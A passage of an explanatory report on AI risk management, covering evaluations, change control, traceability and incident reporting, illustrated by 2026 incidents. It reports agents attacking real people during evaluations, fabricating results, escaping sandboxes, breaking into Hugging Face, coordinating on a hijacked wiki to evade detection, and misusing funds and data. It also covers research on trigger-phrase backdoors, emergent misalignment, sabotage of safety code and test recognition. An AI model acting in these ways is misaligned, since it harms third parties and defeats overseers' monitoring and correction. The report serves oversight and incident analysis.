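Because UK AISI had the transcript, its researchers could rerun the episode safely. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) cut the transcript off just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They condensed it into the kind of summary that agents use to keep track of long tasks, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns while a simulator produced realistic responses, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the scope of its task and whether it would harm a real person.

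It took about four additions, on average, for Mythos 5 to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and harmful. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people.

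This result counts heavily against tests like Birch's questionnaire, because a model could answer all 500 questions correctly and still misuse a password during a difficult task. The replay covers only cybersecurity, though, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not know whether the gap is as wide in other kinds of work.

### Hazards that nobody thought to test

Critics of evaluations object that testers find only what they thought to look for. The July incident is a partial exception, since the researchers set out to measure hacking skill and came across deception. But if the agent had not caused unusual network traffic, they might have recorded its score without noticing the deception.

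METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, suggests one way to look more widely. It covers the risk that AI agents inside the companies that build them act against those companies' wishes. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how staff used the models. METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also examined the companies' monitoring and collected incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests.

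METR documented 44 incidents, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes as cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. The incidents include escapes from test environments, fabricated results and attempts to conceal what the agents had done. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. It was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

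METR judged that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

The 44 incidents do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed without incident. Some came from the companies' own reports, so a company that looked harder could have contributed more. The incidents do show that several kinds of misconduct occur, since one genuine case of each is enough to establish that, and they came from a wider search than any one test could provide. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for this type of risk than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release.

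Some hazards may appear only during long use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting an earlier model, Mythos Preview, work more widely as an agent inside the company. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The institute still considers testing before deployment necessary, but argues that developers should rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring their use and renewing permission regularly.

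The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on pre-release tests alone. It weakens the broader case for a risk-management process less, because monitoring a model in use and searching its transcripts are also systematic, recorded ways of looking for hazards.

### Testers who do not try hard enough

A model may also fail a dangerous task because the testers did not draw out its full ability, a problem known as weak elicitation. An attacker who gave the same model more tools, time and instructions might succeed. UK AISI's finding about computing caps is evidence that weak elicitation happens in practice.

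The problem is harder when the test involves people. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although growing cells depends partly on judging their health by eye. This suggests weak elicitation, but participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells, the only task where enough people succeeded for the researchers to check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues could not determine how far the models lacked the necessary ability and how far novices failed to elicit it.

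Testers can reduce the risk of underestimating a model's capability by using skilled operators, raising the computing budget until the results level off, and recording how much effort they made. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, they should record that too, because the true capability is then probably higher. Even after these steps, someone may later find a better method of eliciting the capability.

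Trying harder to elicit a model's full capabilities also makes the test more dangerous. In July, UK AISI gave models internet access and removed the filters to avoid underestimating them, and these choices allowed Mythos 5 to reach real people. Testing without internet access is safer, but testers then have to build a convincing imitation of the internet, which the model may recognize as fake.

### Models that recognise tests

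A model's suspicions about a test could make the results misleading. If it suspects that its surroundings are simulated and its targets imaginary, it may attack more readily than it would in real use, and the test would exaggerate the danger. If it suspects that testers are checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test would understate the danger.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured both kinds of suspicion in eight models. They wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which an agent could attack an unrelated outsider, such as the maintainer of a public software project. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and read its written reasoning to see why it stopped and how it interpreted the situation.

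| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so | Stated that the results from its tools were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
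| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack where the opportunity was easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reasons, but it belongs to a group of newer Anthropic models that suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The fall from 60% to almost nothing could therefore reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests or both, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently attribute it to better alignment.

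A lack of suspicion in a model's written reasoning is also weak evidence that the model could not tell it was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of cases, but identified one in 45% when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

More realistic tests would help, and UK AISI is working on them, but an agent can tell from small clues that it is being tested. In an experiment that the institute published in April 2026, an agent inside one of its closed test environments identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite initial countermeasures.

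When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this weakens a clean result more than a bad one. An attack in a simulation still matters even if the model indicated that it knew nobody would be hurt, as GPT-6 Astra usually did, because in July Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in tests as important evidence even when the model has said that the situation is simulated. For a clean result, the record needs to include how often the model suspected a test, both unprompted and when asked. Without those figures, a customer comparing two agents with no failures can't tell whether either would behave the same way at work.

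## Can change control and traceability link a failure to its cause?

An evaluation describes one version of a system, and developers rarely leave a system unchanged for long. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Change control is meant to stop people from relying on old test results after the system has changed. If something still goes wrong, traceability helps them work backwards from the failure to its cause.

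### One change, step by step

Suppose customers complain that the office agent from Alder, the careful firm in the earlier examples, gives up too easily. A product manager proposes telling the agent to try every available option before asking for help. This would add one sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation.

Change control starts from a baseline, an exact record of what is running, including the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and monitoring settings. The manager records the new sentence as a change from that baseline and gives a reason for it. A safety engineer then assesses which entries in the risk register the change could affect. She picks the one about colleagues' passwords, because an agent told to try everything may try those too.

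Alder reruns its mock office on both versions. The old version again uses a planted password in about 12 of 10,000 refusals, but the new version does so in 45. Refusals still occur in 0.5% of real tasks, so the new version's expected rate is 2.25 unauthorised logins per 100,000 tasks. Alder's limit is 1, so the named approver, who has the authority to reject the change, sends it back.

If the new version had passed, Alder would have released it in stages, starting with perhaps 1% of its traffic. Staff would have monitored the results and kept the old version ready so that they could roll back to that baseline.

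A staged release could not have replaced the mock office, though. Alder's customers run 50,000 tasks a day, so a release to 1% of traffic would cover 500. At 2.25 unauthorised logins per 100,000 tasks, the firm would wait about 89 days on average to see one. Staged releases are good at catching common or conspicuous faults, such as crashes, but with rare hazards they mostly limit the damage.

### From an output back to a decision

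If the agent does misuse a password, Alder needs an unbroken chain of records to find out why.

| Record | What Alder can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Task log | When the login happened, for which customer and on which server |
| Configuration | The system prompt, tools and permissions in force at that moment |
| Model version | Which weights were running (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) |
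| Training run | The data, tasks and reward signals that produced those weights |
| Approval | Who accepted the change, and on what test results |

Reward signals are the scores that training uses to make some responses more likely and others less likely. If Alder logged the model version but not the prompt, its staff could not tell whether a retrained model or a new sentence in the prompt had caused the login.

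After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure it has no permission to touch. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when OpenAI replaced its simple research prompts with the prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its commercial coding agent. An investigator couldn't tell these two set-ups apart from a log that recorded only the model version.

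Articles 11 and 12 of the EU AI Act will make parts of this chain compulsory for high-risk systems, on the same delayed timetable as Article 9. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before putting a system on the market, and to keep the documentation up to date. Under Annex IV, it must include the system's version, how the provider developed and trained the system, test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and relevant changes over the system's life.

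Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically for as long as it is in use. The logs must help people spot risky situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in operation. Other articles require providers to keep the documentation for ten years and any logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not ensure that a failure can be traced to its cause. A provider can describe its training methods well and still delete the transcripts of the training run, which might be the only evidence of what the model was rewarded for. Six months may also be too short for a slow investigation. The two articles would not have applied to most of the failures below anyway, because a general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system under the Act.

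### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had most of the steps of change control. Its staff tested many small adjustments to the training separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. Experts also talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it. The automated evaluations and the user trial looked good, but some experts said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

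OpenAI's own testers were the first to notice anything, and the process failed at approval as well as at testing. Rollback worked much better. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and other signals had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Finding the cause was harder. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to produce the sycophancy. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The user trial was poorly suited to exposing this fault because it also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to be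 rated well.

To be sure of the cause, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with some of the changes left out. Five changes, for example, can form 26 combinations of two or more, and each would need its own training run.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when metrics looked good. It also admitted that it had disclosed too little about its changes in the release notes, which made it harder for outsiders to connect the new behaviour with the update.

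### A review that an employee could skip

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a change reached users without review. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that answers users on the social network X. Grok then started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games and a streaming service. X users noticed the same day, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025).

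xAI already had a review process for changes to the prompt. In a statement reported in Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorized'* (2025), the company said that an employee had circumvented it. xAI promised checks to prevent staff from changing the prompt without review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on the software site GitHub. The first of these would have been the most useful in May, because a rule that changes need review does little if the software will release an unreviewed one.

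xAI could give the time of the change and describe the instruction, but as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out, the company did not say who was responsible. Outsiders can therefore follow the trail from Grok's posts to its prompt, but no further.

Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic tropes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code elsewhere in the system had brought back retired instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. A baseline covering only the current prompt would not help with this kind of fault, because other code can add to the model's input.

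The published prompts did not settle the matter either. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found that one line xAI blamed for the July failure was missing from the history of prompts on GitHub. xAI was copying the prompts there by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each one automatically when it goes live. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), as of November 2025 xAI was still publishing Grok's prompts and Anthropic was publishing those of its Claude apps, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their frontier systems.

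### Faults outside the model

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's account, traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run the models.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made this fault far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and could make the model discard the most probable next word.

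Anthropic ran evaluations and released changes to small groups first, but these steps didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users noticed it first, and in *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident, the company thanked them for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. Its engineers had no clear way to match those reports to recent changes, and privacy controls limited which conversations they could read. More traceability would have sped up the investigation, but some of it would have reduced users' privacy.

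A good log can greatly reduce the testing needed to detect a fault, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a model normally fails 10% of the questions in a test, but fails 20% on the wrong servers, which handle 0.8% of requests. The overall failure rate then rises from 10% to only 10.08%. Engineers would need about 2.2 million questions before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the log records which server answered each question, they can compare the two kinds of server directly, and about 200 questions on each would be enough.

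Records can also preserve a mistaken explanation. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a fault in how the model chose words. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed the compiler bug that the workaround had been hiding. They could still undo the change without fully understanding the bug. Anthropic rolled back the new code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, even though it had been unable to reproduce the bug on that model.

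Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the live service and better tools for investigating users' reports. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), objected that the company seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and was relying on evaluations instead.

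The improvements did not prevent a similar episode in March and April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Anthropic's coding product worse, and again credits user reports with leading to the fixes. One change contained a bug that several human and automated code reviews missed, and the engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Another was a prompt instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. The engineers later removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a wider set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to the product's system prompt.

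Because the code was stored, Anthropic could also check whether a proposed improvement to its review process would have caught a real failure. It gave the faulty change to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### What the training records contained

Engineers can delete a line from a prompt in seconds and test what happens. Tracing behaviour back to training is harder because they can't remove a reward from a finished training run, so they depend heavily on what they saved during the run.

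After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI examined stored records of the training and evaluation runs behind the models involved, as part of a wider review of millions of task attempts. These records included the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes while it works.

OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour that later caused trouble. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files into the environment that held the library, copied the code and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a specific time on a site that offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded for completing the task.

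The reviewers also found that agents increasingly probed out-of-bounds infrastructure over part of one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant overall, so monitoring only the total would have missed a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as sharing data that an agent should not have passed on.

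The evaluation was part of the cause. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI suspects that some of those 198 are impossible. Agents improvised a message board inside OpenAI's systems, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were unsolved ones. They were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

This is strong evidence for keeping training records. Without them, OpenAI could have tested the finished model and found that it broke rules, but would not have known that breaking rules had earned rewards. The records do not fully prove that the rewards caused the increase. Later tasks might have been harder or had more broken tools, which could also lead to more probing. Researchers would have to repeat the training without rewarding the cheating to separate these explanations.

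However, OpenAI made these measurements only after the break-in. Much of the evidence existed during training, but OpenAI had mainly monitored the chains of thought of models that staff used for coding, rather than those in research workloads such as training runs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It is now extending this monitoring to training and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene during a run.

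### Small changes with broad effects

Change control relies on someone being able to judge what a proposed change might affect. In ordinary software, an engineer can look up which parts of a program use the changed code and test those first. This sometimes fails, as with Anthropic's compiler bug, but it gives the engineer a place to start. Training adjusts many weights at once, and nobody can tell from the weights which behaviours will change.

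In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the existing model further) on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

On eight questions the researchers had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure overstates how often it would misbehave in general. Even 6% is a large side effect for training that contained only code.

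In the comparison groups, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user's request explained that it was for a computer security class. A reviewer who assessed the change by checking only the code would have found no difference between the two flawed datasets, yet only one of them produced a broadly misaligned model.

Repeating the old tests may not help either. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained the model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so a tester who did not know the phrase would almost certainly have approved the model.

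Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, have since produced the effect by training models instead on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Misaligned answers reached 40% in some models, and the effect also appeared in a much smaller model with only half a billion weights.

These experiments used deliberately bad training data, so they do not show how often a normal update has such effects. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) came closer to normal practice. Researchers at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's own training where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Standard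 safety training made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it worked as an agent. A developer who repeated only the chat tests would have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

Examining a model's internal activity may make the effects of training easier to see. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of OpenAI models before and after fine-tuning. They found a pattern they called a "toxic persona", whose strength helped to predict whether a model would become misaligned. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. Checks like this could warn a developer about a change that its usual tests miss, but only if the misalignment leaves a recognisable pattern.

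### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have also had to decide how freely manufacturers can update AI. A US manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission.

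The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, asks the manufacturer to describe each planned change, to set out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and to assess the benefits and risks, including those of the changes in combination. The manufacturer must set the acceptance criteria beforehand, and the device must keep its intended use.

A firm whose software flags likely strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 92% of the strokes in a test set that the firm kept out of training, with no more false alarms than before. If the new version finds only 90%, the firm cannot release it under the plan. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Substantial modifications require a new assessment, but changes that the provider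 specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

Such a plan suits a device with one job and an agreed measure of success, and a general-purpose model has neither. A plan for OpenAI's April 2025 update would probably have listed the evaluations OpenAI was already using, and the update would have passed them. The requirement to assess changes in combination would have been more useful, since OpenAI suspects that the combination caused the failure. A plan could also have settled beforehand what to do if expert testers had doubts about a model that users liked. OpenAI had to decide that after it had seen the good ratings.

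## Does incident reporting turn failures into corrections?

A change plan covers only the problems that somebody foresaw. The rest appear as incidents. To learn from an incident, a developer's staff have to notice it, record it, grade its severity, escalate it, contain it, find the cause, fix it, check the fix and share what happened.

Suppose Alder's office agent, working at a law firm, tries to log in with a colleague's password and the monitor blocks it. Nobody has been harmed, so the engineer on duty could easily clear the alert. If incident reporting works, she notices that this is more than a routine refusal, records it, and saves the task log before the system deletes it. She then grades the event by what could have happened. The agent could have opened confidential client files, so the grade is high and she has to escalate the event to somebody who can stop the agent.

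That person immediately revokes the agent's login access at that customer to contain the hazard, because finding the cause may take weeks. Investigators eventually learn that a software update moved a password file to where the agent could read it. They fix the update, rerun the mock office to check the fix, and warn other customers and other firms with similar agents.

If the engineer had cleared the alert instead, Alder's incident log would have looked better. A log can be short because the firm has few incidents or because its staff report few of them, and both have happened in other industries.

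### Pilots and hospitals

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

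The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts can call a reporter for details before they remove anything that identifies the person and add the report to a public database. They also alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards. In return, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years.

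Those numbers show that many people will report their own mistakes if doing so is safe and useful to them. They do not prove that the system made flying safer, and because reporting is voluntary, they do not measure how often mistakes occur.

US hospitals also have reporting systems, with much worse results. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, found that these systems captured about 14% of cases where care had harmed a patient, although every hospital in the sample had one. Reviewers identified the cases from the medical records of a sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, then asked the hospitals which ones their systems had captured. A follow-up in 2025 found that hospitals were still missing about half.

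Fear of punishment probably explains only part of the gap. In the 2012 study, about 61% of all harmful events were ones that staff did not think they had to report, and another 25% were of a kind that they usually reported but did not this time. A pilot who descends too low generally knows it was a mistake, whereas a nurse may see a harmful side effect as a normal part of treatment. AI developers are often closer to the nurse's position, because an agent that works around an obstacle can look competent.

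The inspectors could calculate the 14% only because they had evidence other than the reports. AI developers that keep transcripts can do the same by searching a sample of them for misconduct and calculating what share staff had already reported.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The best-documented test of whether incident reporting leads to corrections in AI came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings the company had before the breach.

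Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside the company's systems. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

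On 4 July, the agents' activity brought the service down. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and told its maker about the flaw. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board.

Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the evaluation. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that its investigators had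 found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI noticed signs of trouble three times before the breach, the first more than six weeks ahead. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The late-May sighting did not reach the leaders who handled the July response. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it on 5 July.

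The July response completed more of the correction process. Within about two days, staff contained the problem and found and fixed one cause, a software flaw. But a second cause remained. Agents stuck on a task would keep looking for a way out and tell one another what they found. To check the fix properly, somebody would have had to test whether agents could still get out by any other route, as well as the one OpenAI had just closed.

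OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, so the case is a clear example of an insufficient process. The process may still have helped. The investigators made the link to Hugging Face within a day of the 19 July alert, partly because both companies had kept records they could compare.

### Stopping first and asking afterwards

Most of OpenAI's changes to incident response concern who has to act and when. The company is writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

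On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, responders who were unsure would have needed a reason to let it continue, and they could hardly have called the alert false, since they had found agents using the message board. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and somebody could have given this one a lower grade.

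False alarms will give managers a reason to work around the rule. Suppose the monitor sends 40 severe alerts a month, of which two are real, and staff can dismiss 80% of the 38 false ones within half an hour. They would then pause about eight harmless runs a month along with the two dangerous ones. If managers find that too expensive, they can reduce the number of pauses without changing the rule, by classifying fewer alerts as severe.

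OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after it knew what had happened, and a known incident is easier to detect than a new kind. The real alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it. An extra alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the run, so the 30-minute rule may matter more than the monitoring.

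Outsiders have since tested part of the fix, OpenAI's internal monitoring. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

It is hard to tell how many of the improvements resulted from the incident. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and introduced new safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required a pause at that level. The company said the incident added urgency, but some of these corrections might have happened without it.

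### What other developers did with the news

OpenAI's disclosure quickly prompted a competitor to check its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found the three intrusions by Claude models described earlier, the first of which dated from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

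Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look, and the victims were not going to prompt it to do so. This is about the strongest evidence from 2026 that disclosing one failure can lead to the discovery of another.

Working out the cause took longer than finding the cases. In July, Anthropic considered the intrusions closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its evaluators had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. In September, it reassessed the intrusions and called the models' actions misaligned. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still attacked. The diagnosis matters because correcting an operational failure requires a better-sealed test environment, while correcting misalignment also requires changing how the company trains its models.

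### The German wiki

OpenAI was slower to share another case. In May 2026, its agents began using DseWiki, a German website for programmers, as a message board where they exchanged ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. CP24's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters story, reports more than 15,000 edits. The site had received about 20 in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

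The site's moderator started deleting pages in June, and the agents responded by making backups. In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, found the activity while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters published their findings on 4 September. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and the next day the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

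Four people also told Reuters that attempts to widen OpenAI's investigation of agent activity had met internal resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports OpenAI's explanation that it handled Hugging Face as a security incident, for which it had an established procedure, but regarded the wiki activity as more like a research finding. The hospital inspectors found a similar problem, with staff not reporting events because they did not consider them reportable. The public learned of the wiki activity only because the agents had written on a public website. If they had used a private server, outside researchers would probably have found nothing.

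### OpenAI's published cases and Anthropic's police tip

On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, which here means that a model acted in ways its developers did not intend or authorise. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case for review by safety and alignment staff. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, with no fixed limit for complex ones. If reviewers decide against publishing a case, an employee who disagrees can take it to senior leadership.

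OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Because the framework is voluntary, the company can still choose not to disclose a case.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most occurred in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four cases published that week all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one of the four, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that did not belong to it and spent the wallet's money to complete a task.

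In another incident, which OpenAI rated critical, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A second model grading the work did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. A developer that relies on automated graders to detect incidents will miss any that the graders fail to flag.

The latest of the 19 cases occurred on 6 October, so OpenAI found and published it within ten days. The new system may be faster, but a list published in mid-October can include only the October incidents that were found quickly, which makes recent delays look shorter than they are. A fair comparison has to wait until OpenAI has had as long to find October's incidents as it had to find June's.

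Anthropic published a similar set of cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorts them into four kinds, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting round restrictions on data. The company judged that the cases had minimal impact.

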